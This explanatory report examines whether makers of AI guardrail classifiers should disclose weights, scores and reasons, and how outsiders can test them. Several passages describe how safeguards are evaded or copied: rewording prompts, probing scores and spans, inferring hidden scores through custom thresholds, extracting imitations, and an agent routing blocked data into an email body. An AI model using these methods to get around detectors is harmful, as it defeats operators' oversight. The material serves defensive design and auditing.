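Later work has found both greater harms and some benefits from secrecy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. In some worst cases, hiding the current classifier multiplies its mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget older versions. With γ = 0.9, the classifier makes ten times as many mistakes.

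In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the classifier's owner announce several possible classifiers and secretly use one. In one artificial test, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% with two possible classifiers and 99.2% with three. Hiding only the threshold helped much less. It discouraged some people from changing their data but couldn't raise the classifier's maximum accuracy.

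### Do these results apply to harmful prompts?

The part of this argument that applies well to guardrails is that a hidden rule hurts honest people who could have complied with it. If a nurse's question about overdoses triggers a guardrail, she might explain the clinical context or use a service meant for hospitals if she knew the rule. She would learn nothing from the detector's weights. This harm is therefore mainly a reason to publish the policy in plain words and tell users which part of it they triggered.

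The protection against dishonest people carries over poorly to prompts. The bank can announce its threshold because unqualified applicants can't afford to reach it, but rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. Rewording has some limit, because a request changed too much will no longer produce the harmful answer. But the theory requires knowing in advance how hard each change is, and nobody can specify that for all possible wordings.

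Loan applicants in these models also get one decision each, whereas someone with a chatbot account can try again immediately. Hikri and Rosenfeld's gains depend on cautious applicants, who change their data only if the change would satisfy every classifier on the list. An attacker who can keep retrying can try changes that might fail. The price of opacity also treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. For a detector of weapons instructions, one miss may matter more than a thousand false alarms, so secrecy could be worthwhile even if it raised the total number of errors.

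### What the makers do, and why

Some companies currently publish their detectors, and others keep them secret. Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard classifiers since 2023, including Llama Guard 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta wrote in its paper on the first Llama Guard that it released the weights so researchers could develop the model further and adapt it. OpenAI emphasises that operators can write their own policy and change it without retraining the model. Both reasons concern usefulness to other developers, and neither depends on openness making the detector harder to fool.

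Anthropic published the method of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 but kept the weights private. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and forbidden, and used language models to generate training examples from it. Classifiers trained on these examples check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic says it chose this design because staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples when a threat changes. That flexibility doesn't depend on secret weights, but keeping them secret denies attackers a copy to practise on. A 2026 version also uses the main model's activations, as Google's probes do, so its weights would be of little use to anyone without access to the main model.

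The two approaches suit different jobs. Llama Guard covers many kinds of unwanted content for many kinds of operators, who need to test and adjust it. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly against a few very serious dangers, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, where it matters more if even one capable attacker can practice against the detector. Comparing their results therefore can't settle whether secrecy works. Anderson wanted studies of software that had split into an open and a closed version. The equivalent here would be to have equally skilled testers attack the same detector with and without access to its weights.

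Secrecy is no guarantee in any case, because people have bypassed closed guardrails and have built imitations of them.

### Which parts are worth hiding?

Of the seven items that a maker can withhold, the training data and the weights gain most from secrecy.

| Item | Gain from secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | High | It may be dangerous or private, and few defenders need all of it |
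| Weights | High if hosted, lower in a sealed copy | Secrecy prevents unlimited private rehearsal |
| Thresholds | Low to moderate | Attackers can estimate them, but makers can change them cheaply |
| Measured performance | Low | Buyers need it; attackers learn at most which categories are weak |
| Architecture | Low | Anthropic and Google have published theirs in outline and still rely on the detectors |
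| Policy | Low, often negative | Honest users need it to comply and to contest mistakes |
| Interface | None | Customers can't use the detector without it |

A list of the detector's known misses should be kept confidential, like the weights, even though it may come from the same tests as the performance figures. It fits Swire's "information sharing" category because the maker and its auditors need the list to repair the detector, but an attacker could use it the same day.

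In a rule engine, the detailed policy and the detector can be the same text. Publishing a list of 174 patterns shows an attacker exactly what the engine looks for. The maker can keep the patterns secret and publish only the general aim ("block commands that delete customer data"), which reveals very little, but should expect the patterns to become known if the engine visibly blocks every match.

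## What can a detector report without giving away how it works?

A detector can keep its weights and training data secret and still report which policy clause it applied, which version ran and which item it judged. Exact scores and highlighted passages reveal more about its design. Even yes-or-no answers reveal something, because anyone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the detector, which is called model extraction. The maker therefore has to decide who can see each field of the report.

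### The report on one blocked email

Suppose a detector blocks the email with the internal price list attached. Its report can contain signals, which describe the detector's judgement of the email, and references, which are identifiers that authorised people can look up. The table gives five of each, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Who needs it, and for what | What it reveals about the design |
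|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Block | The operator's software, to hold the email | Which side of the threshold this email is on |
| Policy category | Confidential data | The operator, to send the case to the right team | Which categories exist |
| Severity band | High | The operator, to decide which cases to review first | The approximate score |
| Score | 0.91 | An auditor, to check where the threshold should be | How far this email is from passing |
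| Span | The attachment's file name | A reviewer, to check that the detector reacted to the right thing | Which parts of the input affect the verdict |
| Policy clause | 4.2 | The user, to see whether the rule applies | Nothing beyond the published policy |
| Detector version | 2026-09-14 | The operator, to see whether an update changed the verdict | When the maker updates |
| Input fingerprint | 9c1f… | An auditor, to confirm that the record is about this exact email | Nothing |
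| Event number | 7KQ2 | The user, to contest this decision | Nothing, if it is random |
| Sealed-record pointer | R-7KQ2 | An auditor, to find the full record | Nothing without permission to open it |

The score and the span are the most revealing fields. A sender who sees the score can make small changes to the email and learn which ones bring it closer to passing, even while the detector blocks every version. The span shows where to make the changes. If it covers only the attachment's file name, the sender may guess that renaming the file is enough. But the operator's reviewer needs the same span, because it suggests that the detector reacted to the name and perhaps did not check the file's contents.

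References reveal little about a detector because they don't depend on its calculations, but a careless maker can still make them leak information. A clause number should point to a sentence in the published policy, such as "do not send internal prices to customers". If a rule engine instead gave the number of the text pattern that matched, a sender could learn the engine's patterns one at a time. Consecutive event numbers would show how many items the maker handles between two queries. Anyone who guesses the text of a short message can confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint and comparing the two fingerprints, unless the maker mixes a secret key into the computation.

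The sealed record contains what the report omits, such as the score, the span and the threshold at the time. It can be split so that the operator keeps the email and the maker keeps the detector's internal results, with the fingerprint linking the two. Neither then has to reveal its secrets to the other before a dispute arises.

### Log formats that can carry the report

Operators can already record most of these fields in a published format. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* documents a log record for security staff who trace what an agent did. Its fields include the decision, a code and a reason for it, the policy's number and version, the detector's version, a hash of the input and an external event number. The format has no separate field for a sealed record, but the event number could point to one. Microsoft recommends attaching each record to the model call or tool call that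 the guardrail protects. If several guardrails check the same call, each can have its own record.

The record has fifteen fields, but only the type of decision and the type of item are required. A detector could report only "deny" and "tool_call" and still satisfy the format. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes a further record for details of what the detector found, in which the risk category and severity are required and the score and policy number are optional. The maker of a closed detector can therefore withhold the score and still produce a valid record. But an operator that wants the detector version and policy clause for every event has to require them in the contract.

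OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, lists a label, such as "pass" or "fail", and a numerical score for evaluations of AI systems. It has moved both to a separate set of conventions for generative AI. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, those conventions are still in development, and their evaluation record can also include an explanation.

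The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs from different products. The AWS Open Source Blog reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added support for AI workloads. The additions describe the model and the context of the message, and according to lmodel's reference pages, they attach to general events such as an API call or a program launch. An operator could report the detector's verdict as a "detection finding", OCSF's event type for security alerts. A sample finding in Tenzir's documentation has a severity number and a short message.

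None of these formats requires the operator to store the email's text in the log. NVIDIA warns that logs of full prompts and responses can contain personal information, and tells users of its guardrail library to capture them only when necessary. Logging the blocked email in full would copy the internal prices into a system that more people can probably read. If the operator logs only a fingerprint, the text can stay in the sealed record.

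### How US lenders explain refusals

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they have kept their scoring formulas secret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant the right to specific reasons. Regulation B and its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, require the lender to disclose the main reasons, which must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

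Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) adds that a lender using a "black-box" model must give the same specific reasons as any other lender, and that not understanding its own model is no defence.

The CFPB withdrew that circular and 66 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. Regulation B changed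 on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern unintended discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them affects the duty to give reasons.

A detector's maker could adopt several of these rules. "Your message scored 0.91" is like "you didn't reach the qualifying score", and it gives an honest user no useful information while helping an attacker. "The attachment's confidentiality label" is like "length of residence", because it names the factor without revealing the formula. When a lender uses two stages, such as a scoring system followed by human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if the first was undecided and the second led to the refusal. Likewise, if a small classifier is unsure about an email and a language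 model then blocks it, the reasons should cover what counted against the email in both.

The reason a detector reports also has to be true, which is harder to ensure for some detectors than for others. A rule engine can identify the rule that matched. A neural classifier can report its highest-scoring category, but it has no list of points per factor to explain the score. A language-model judge can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect what determined its verdict. In its circular, the CFPB raised the same concern about explanations produced after the fact, which only approximate the model, and said lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

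A message is much easier to change than a credit history, so a guardrail's reasons have to be less detailed than a lender's when the factor behind the decision is easy to change and the harm is serious.

### What the user, operator and auditor should each see

A detector can give each reader a different part of the report. The employee whose email it blocked needs a reason and a way to appeal: "We did not send this email because the attachment may be for internal use only (clause 4.2). To contest this, quote event 7KQ2." The operator also gets the category, severity band, detector version and fingerprint, to count flags by category, notice a jump after an update and find the email when the employee appeals. An auditor who needs to know whether the detector was right can open the sealed record under a confidentiality agreement.

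An agent complicates this arrangement because it can also act on the reason. If the agent that proposed the email learns that the attachment caused the block, it may paste the internal prices into the body and try again. The operator's software can prevent this by showing the reason to the employee and telling the agent only that the call failed.

The arrangement also depends on who can become an operator. Any developer can use OpenAI's free moderation service, so an attacker can get everything an operator gets. The maker of such a service should treat the operator's part of the report as public. A maker that sells only to companies it has checked can safely include more in that part.

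### How much one answer reveals

A field with *L* possible values can reveal at most log₂ *L* bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Field | Possible values | Most bits per query |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 |
| Severity band | 4 | 2 |
| One of 13 categories, or none | 14 | 3.8 |
| Score with 1,000 levels | 1,000 | 10.0 |
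| Span of whole words in a 100-word message | 5,050 | 12.3 |

Ordinary traffic reveals much less than these maximums. If a detector flags 1% of messages, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always "allow". Someone who sends borderline messages, about half of which pass, gets close to one bit from each verdict. OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score for each of its 13 categories, so one reply could carry up to 130 bits even if the service rounded every score to 1,000 levels.

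These limits don't determine how many answers an imitator needs. A hundred thousand verdicts contain at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, which is far less than the weights of a typical neural text classifier. But an imitator doesn't need the weights, because they can start from a public language model that already recognises threats or medical advice and use the verdicts only to learn which cases this maker's detector flags. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, reported that answers alone can be enough to imitate a commercial guardrail's policy.

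A maker that hides the score can also disclose it by accident if customers can set the threshold. They can send the same item repeatedly with different thresholds, halving the range of possible scores each time, so ten verdicts are enough to find a score among 1,000 levels. A service that accepts a custom threshold with each request, as in one of LiteLLM's examples, therefore lets customers work out its scores.

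Judges that write free-text explanations have no such small limit on what each answer can reveal, and they might repeat parts of a confidential policy or their training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes a measure for leaks of training text from language models in general. A model meets the standard at level *b* if an attacker needs at least 2^*b* queries on average to make it produce any protected passage of a given length. At *b* = 20, that is about a million queries. A detector that instead picks one of 32 fixed reason codes reveals at most 5 bits per answer and can't quote anything.

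### Caliber: less accurate answers for suspicious accounts

Makers can watch for accounts that seem to be collecting a detector's answers to build an imitation, but blocking them risks cutting off legitimate heavy users, whose activity looks similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, suggest keeping a suspicious account open but giving it less accurate answers, while other accounts get the normal ones.

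A classifier computes a raw score for each of *K* possible answers and chooses the highest. Caliber adds a random number to each score, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². A little noise mostly disturbs the scores of the answers not chosen, which someone copying the classifier could otherwise learn from, but more noise changes which answer is chosen.

The same σ can barely affect one model and ruin another, because models differ in how widely they spread their scores. Caliber therefore measures noise relative to the gap between the highest and second-highest score. If *S* is the median gap over a set of validation items, the relative noise is

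*v* = σ²/*S*²

The provider then chooses how much accuracy the account should keep. Wang and colleagues express accuracy as the share *Ã* of the model's advantage over guessing that survives the noise, and they found that it falls along an S-shaped curve:

*Ã* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + (*v*/*v*₅₀)^*p*)

Here *v*₅₀ is the noise level at the middle of the fall, *p* is its steepness and *c* is the small share that remains under heavy noise. The provider fits all three on the validation items and solves the equation for *v*. Suppose a model answers 72% of four-option questions correctly, and the provider wants a suspicious account to get three quarters of that accuracy, or 54%. Guessing would score 25%, so *Ã* = (54 − 25)/(72 − 25) = 0.62. With invented values of *v*₅₀ = 1, *p* = 1 and *c* = 0, the equation gives *v* = 0.62. If the median gap is 2, the provider adds noise with variance 0.62 ×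 2² ≈ 2.5.

This calibration was accurate in tests on more than thirty combinations of models and datasets. For eight language models answering multiple-choice questions, the accuracy after adding noise differed from the target by an average of 1.4% of the target value, and by 3.4% at worst. For 25 image-classification cases, the average difference was 1.1% and the worst was 5.0%. A provider can skip the fitting by using a curve from other models, but doing so raised the average error on a new language model to 8.2%.

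**Repeated queries.** An attacker can try to remove the noise by sending the same item *M* times and averaging the answers. Averaging *M* independent random numbers divides their variance by *M*, so the remaining noise is *v*/*M*. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error. To reduce the noise to a usable level *v*_use, the attacker therefore needs

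*M* ≥ *v*/*v*_use

With *v* = 1 and *v*_use = 0.05, that is 1/0.05 = 20 queries for one item. The provider can also generate the noise from the item itself, so every repeat gets the same answer and averaging the repeats doesn't remove the noise. The attacker then has to write many near-copies of each item to average over.

The bound applies to one item at a time, and Wang and colleagues say it does not imply a lower bound on the effort needed to copy a whole model. An imitation learns from thousands of different items, and the noise partly cancels out across them. In an image experiment at the 75% setting, training on one noisy answer per image cancelled roughly 40% of the intended loss. One imitation's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 60.4% with sixteen, almost matching the 60.5% it reached without the defence. When the noise depended on the image, accuracy with sixteen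 queries was only 50.3%.

The language-model results were mixed. Three smaller models were trained on a larger model's answers to 12,042 questions. Without noise, they gained 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. At the 75% setting, the two stronger smaller models gained nothing, but the weakest still gained 2.3 points.

Wang and colleagues didn't test their noise defence on guardrails, where it could be dangerous. If noise flips a verdict from "block" to "allow", the operator's users receive the harmful item. If a detector has 90% recall and the noise flips one verdict in five at random, it would block 74 of 100 harmful items instead of 90. If the maker wrongly flagged a busy hospital's account, the hospital would have a much weaker guardrail and might not know it. Wang and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical systems, and they want flagged users to be able to appeal.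 The maker could add noise only to the reported score and leave the verdict exact, but then an imitator could train on the verdicts.

### Honest testers look like imitators

An auditor measuring a detector and an imitator trying to copy it both send thousands of items, many of them borderline, and may repeat some to check whether the answers are consistent. If the maker's monitoring flags the auditor's account and degrades the answers it receives, the audit will understate how well the detector works for customers. In the example above, measured recall would be 74% instead of 90%, and the same flips would raise a true false-positive rate of 5% to a measured 23%.

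Noise changes the verdicts on borderline items most often, because a small amount is enough to change them. At the 75% setting in Wang and colleagues' language-model tests, noise changed 39.1% of all answers, but 59.8% of answers for the fifth of items with the narrowest gap between the top two scores. An auditor trying to find exactly where a detector fails would therefore get the least reliable answers.

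The auditor may not notice the noise. If the maker draws new noise for every query, a repeated item gets varying scores, which is a warning sign. If the noise depends only on the item, the repeated scores all agree and the detector seems perfectly consistent. This second version of Caliber resists averaging best and is also the hardest for an honest tester to detect.

### Rounding, query limits or registered testers?

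A maker can discourage imitators in other ways, which differ in how much they hinder testers.

| Remedy | Effect on an imitator | Effect on an honest tester |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding scores to a band or verdict | Removes detail, but verdicts may suffice | Recall and false-positive rate stay measurable; other measures need more items |
| Noise for flagged accounts | Raises the cost, by an unproven amount | May measure a worse detector than customers use |
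| Query limits | Slow one account; weak against many | Slow or prevent large tests |
| Registered test accounts | None directly, but the maker can be stricter with everyone else | Exact answers, but the maker knows who is testing |

Rounding scores protects a detector less than you would expect from the bit counts. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, an imitator who received only the winning label, with no noise added, reached the same 60.5% accuracy as one who received all the scores. This result comes from one dataset, and scores may matter more when the imitator can make fewer queries. Still, the main reason to hide scores from users is that scores help them adjust a particular message until it passes.

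Auditors can still measure recall and the false-positive rate after rounding, because both depend only on verdicts. Some auditors also want to check the hidden scores. For example, if a maker says its scores are probabilities, about 80% of the items that score 0.8 should be harmful. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this with one yes-or-no answer per item, provided the tester can choose the threshold.

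One method estimates the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). For each item, the tester picks a random threshold *T* between 0 and 1 and asks whether the hidden score reaches it. A harmful item that falls short counts as an error of 2(1 − *T*), and a harmless item that reaches the threshold counts as 2*T*. All other answers count as zero. For a harmful item with a hidden score of 0.7, the average error over all thresholds is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, which is the item's squared error. With 3,000 labelled items, seeing only yes-or-no answers instead of scores adds at most about 0.01 to the standard error of the estimate.

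Measuring how far the probabilities are from the true frequencies can take many more items. Ignoring constants, the error bounds that Plaud and colleagues compare imply that a tester would need 100,000 yes-or-no answers to match 1,000 visible scores. These are upper bounds for particular methods, and a better method may exist. The adjustable threshold also creates the leak described above, so a maker should offer it only to trusted testers and allow one query per item.

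Query limits hinder an honest tester more than a well-organised imitator. A tester limited to 1,000 queries a day would need more than three months to collect those 100,000 answers, while an imitator can spread the work over many accounts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of campaigns to copy Claude's abilities that made more than 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, so even a lifetime limit of 1,000 would have let most of them through. Limits work better when accounts are hard to open, for example because the maker checks each customer's identity.

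An auditor's best option is a registered test account. The maker and auditor agree in writing on the accounts, the number of queries and the detector version, and the maker turns off noise and automatic blocking for those accounts. The auditor can receive scores that ordinary customers don't see, provided it keeps them confidential.

Because the maker knows which queries come from the auditor, it could run them on a better detector than customers get. The auditor can check by also sending a random sample of items through an ordinary customer's account. If both accounts use the same version and threshold, the verdicts should match. If noise flipped one verdict in five on one of the accounts, a sample of 20 items would show at least one mismatch about 99% of the time. If the auditor's version differed from the customers' version on only one item in a hundred, the auditor would need about 460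 items to have the same chance of finding a mismatch.

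## What can testing from outside establish?

A tester can measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate from its verdicts, without the maker revealing anything about the design. The tester can also check whether the detector misses the same items as another one. But the results apply only to the version tested and to items like those in the test.

### Running the test

The tester first has to decide what counts as harmful, and this decision can affect the result more than the choice of detector. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors, 24 of them on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Microsoft's text-checking service caught 52.9% of the harmful prompts. But Microsoft's policy for that service covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and in the four matching categories it caught 347 of 400 prompts, or 87%. It caught 235 of the other 700, which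 were about subjects such as cyberattacks and privacy. A test report should give both percentages, because the 87% measures how well the service enforces its own policy and the 52.9% measures how much of a broader policy it would cover.

Labels for harmless items depend on the policy too. Waibl and colleagues used three collections that include harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training). Lakera Guard, a closed commercial detector, flagged an average of 81.9% of these requests across the three collections. The researchers counted the flags as false alarms because the underlying requests were harmless, but an operator who wants to stop every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would count most of the flags as correct.

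The tester then needs labelled items that the maker hasn't seen. Waibl and colleagues wrote about 30% of their harmful prompts by hand, took about 40% from public collections and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt. Generated items can favour some detectors. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, well ahead of the others, but another Mistral model had generated the synthetic ones. After an unrelated model reworded those, the small model's recall fell to 94%, while the other detectors' results barely changed. The tester may not know which model a closed detector is based on, so items from several sources are safer.

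Harmless items are easier to find. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) describes drawing at least 500 prompts at random from each of eight public collections. The company kept only messages under 5,000 characters, so its test can't show how often a detector wrongly flags a long contract or report. Length also matters for harmful items. Kuamr and colleagues built a set of very long jailbreak prompts because many guardrails can read only a limited amount of text, such as 4,096 tokens.

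Next, the tester fixes the version and settings, and writes down how each reply becomes a verdict. LatticeFlow AI recorded version 2.0.219 of Lakera Guard at its "balanced" level, and counted a message as safe if the reply's flag was false. Waibl and colleagues accessed OpenAI's moderation service through the name that always points to the latest model, so their figures for it aren't tied to a fixed version. Settings can matter as much as the version. Qwen3Guard, an open detector, labels some items "controversial". Its recall was 94.9% when Waibl and colleagues counted those items as harmful, and would have been 82.3% otherwise.

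Some replies contain no verdict. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which Waibl and colleagues used as a judge, gave no readable verdict on about a fifth of the prompts, and they left those prompts out of its score. That is reasonable for comparing how well models judge, but an operator whose guardrail lets content through when there is no verdict should count each missing verdict on a harmful item as a miss.

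### How many items are enough?

A measured rate is only an estimate of the true one, so the tester should report a range with it. Waibl and colleagues use the Wilson interval. If a detector catches a share *p* of *n* independent items, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

OpenAI's service caught 74.1% of 1,100 harmful prompts, which gives an interval from 71.4% to 76.6%.

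A tester needs far more items to show that a detector almost never misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* independent harmful items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With *m* = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. A tester who sees no misses in about 3,000 harmful items can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.1%. The number needed is roughly 3/*m*, and a single miss raises it by more than half.

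| Claim, at 95% confidence | Items needed if there is no miss | Items needed if there is one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Miss rate below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test by chance. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would get through 3,000 items without a miss only about 22% of the time. The sample sizes also apply to each category separately. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the confidence interval for its miss rate still extends to almost 4%.

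The items must also be independent, and those in large test sets often aren't. One of Waibl and colleagues' collections has 8,233 attack prompts, but they are all versions of ten harmful requests. A detector that recognises one version of a request is likely to recognise many others. By Waibl and colleagues' calculation, this makes the variance of the results about 53 times what it would be with the same number of unrelated prompts, so the collection is worth about 8,233/53 ≈ 155 independent items. A detector that caught every prompt in it would have shown a miss rate below about 2% (3/155), rather than below 0.04% (3/8,233).

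### When nearly every alarm is false

Harmful items are rare in most real traffic, so a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share *b* of the items is harmful, and a detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million items, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct. A reviewer would read about 106 flagged items for each harmful one.

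For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To show that, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm. Waibl and colleagues used 300. Qwen3Guard flagged none of them, but the upper end of its confidence interval is 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. An operator can measure the false-positive rate much more precisely by running the detector on its own traffic without blocking anything. If almost all the traffic is harmless, the share the detector flags is close to its false-positive rate.

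The proportion of harmful items in a test also affects F1, the main score in many comparisons. Artificial Analysis averaged F1 over three public collections, including one in which about 7% of the prompts are toxic and another in which 44% are unsafe. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would score 0.70 on the first and 0.92 on the second. An operator comparing detectors therefore needs the recall and false-positive rate behind each F1 score.

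### What published tests have found

Waibl and colleagues' test is the most useful recent one for buyers of closed detectors because it reports both error rates with intervals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded it with a grant, and none of the three authors works for a guardrail company. The table shows their results on prompts for the closed services and for the open detector with the highest recall. The Microsoft figures come from a single run, and the others are averages of five runs.

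| Detector | Recall (95% interval) | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% (87.7–91.3) | 20.3% (16.2–25.2) |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1% (71.4–76.6) | 2.3% (1.1–4.7) |
| Microsoft text analysis | 52.9% (50.0–55.8) | 1.7% (0.7–3.8) |
| Qwen3Guard (open, strict setting) | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) |

On this set, the open detector did better than all three closed ones on both measures. Secrecy may not be the reason, since the services follow different policies and Lakera's main product is protection against attacks. On two collections of prompt injections, Lakera Guard had the highest recall of the 19 systems tested, at 95.6%, with a false-positive rate of 14.4%.

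An earlier test from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), concluded that none of five commercially deployed detectors was good enough for high-stakes use. In that test, Lakera's recall on plainly worded harmful content was 66.5%, according to the *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind the project. The later figure of 89.6% comes from different items, so it doesn't prove that the product improved.

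*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a detector's results change from one field to another. Kang and colleagues extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policies issued by regulators, companies and professional bodies. They then used language models to write examples that broke each rule, along with similar examples that complied with it. They tested 19 detectors, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, on the resulting set of more than 100,000 items. The table gives the recall of three closed services and one open detector, IBM's Granite Guardian.

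| Detector | Streaming platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 34.3% | 27.1% | 53.0% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 17.9% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 46.9% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 13.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82.5% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |

Amazon's recall is almost three times as high on cybersecurity as on the EU AI Act, so a bank could learn very little from an average over all fields about how the service handles financial rules. Many of the low figures again reflect policies that don't cover the subject, as with Microsoft in finance. Granite Guardian has high recall, but its F1 score on streaming platforms was only 0.72, which means that many of its flags were false alarms.

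Even within one field, measured recall depends on the choice of test items. OpenAI's service caught 90% of Waibl and colleagues' cyber prompts, but only 46.9% of Kang and colleagues' cybersecurity items. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, whereas Kang and colleagues wanted examples that broke their rules to varying degrees. Both figures are valid, but each measures the service's recall only on its own set of items.

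Kang and colleagues' funders include several US government agencies, the retailer eBay and Virtue AI, which sells guardrails and employs two of the authors. Virtue AI's own product was not among the 19 tested, but a company in this market still benefits when its competitors do badly. Artificial Analysis' comparison, made with NVIDIA, offers less evidence about closed detectors. Only one of its models, OpenAI's omni-moderation, was available solely as a hosted service, and all 7,232 prompts came from collections that had been public since 2023 or 2024. The Allen Institute for AI made one of these collections and also WildGuard, one of the detectors compared.

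Makers publish their own tests, but the results depend partly on where the test items came from. NeuralTrust reports 91.2% recall and a 2.1% false-positive rate for its jailbreak detector at one setting, on 21,600 items. It tested two of its other detectors on items held out from the same collections it had trained them on. NeuralTrust discloses this, but such items share the sources and labelling practices of the training data, so the detectors will probably do worse on a customer's traffic.

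### Do two layers miss the same items?

An operator who adds a second detector wants to know how many harmful items will get past both. Nobody has to open either detector to find out. The tester runs both on the same harmful items and counts those that only the first missed, those that only the second missed, and those that both missed. If the miss rates are *a* and *b*, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

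P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ·√(*a*(1 − *a*)·*b*(1 − *b*))

If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 5.5% if ρ = 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same items (ρ = 1), in which case the second detector adds nothing. A tester can easily measure the difference. Among 1,000 independent harmful items, they would expect about 10 shared misses if ρ = 0 and about 55 if ρ = 0.5.

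Waibl and colleagues published paired counts for their five best detectors, which allow this calculation. Qwen3Guard alone missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. The table shows how many of those would still be missed with each possible partner. All these models are open, but the calculation uses only their verdicts, so it works equally well for closed models.

| Second detector | Its own misses | Missed by both | Expected if errors were unrelated | Correlation |
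|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 76 | 47 | 4 | 0.70 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 78 | 44 | 4 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 73 | 33 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Mistral's small model as judge | 77 | 31 | 4 | 0.44 |

Granite Guardian and the Mistral model miss almost the same number of prompts on their own, but adding the Mistral model would cut the misses from 56 to 31, while adding Granite Guardian would cut them only to 47. The Mistral model would also add more false alarms, since it flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts and Granite Guardian flagged 0.3%. The two judges from one vendor in Yang's study had a correlation of about 0.44, so these values aren't unusual.

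Shared training data would raise the correlation because both detectors would lack the same examples. If a public collection has no scams written in Hindi, two detectors trained on it may both miss them. A shared base model has a similar effect. If it handles a certain code or language badly, every detector built on it starts with that weakness. But the pair with the highest correlation in the table comes from different suppliers, IBM (Granite Guardian) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard).

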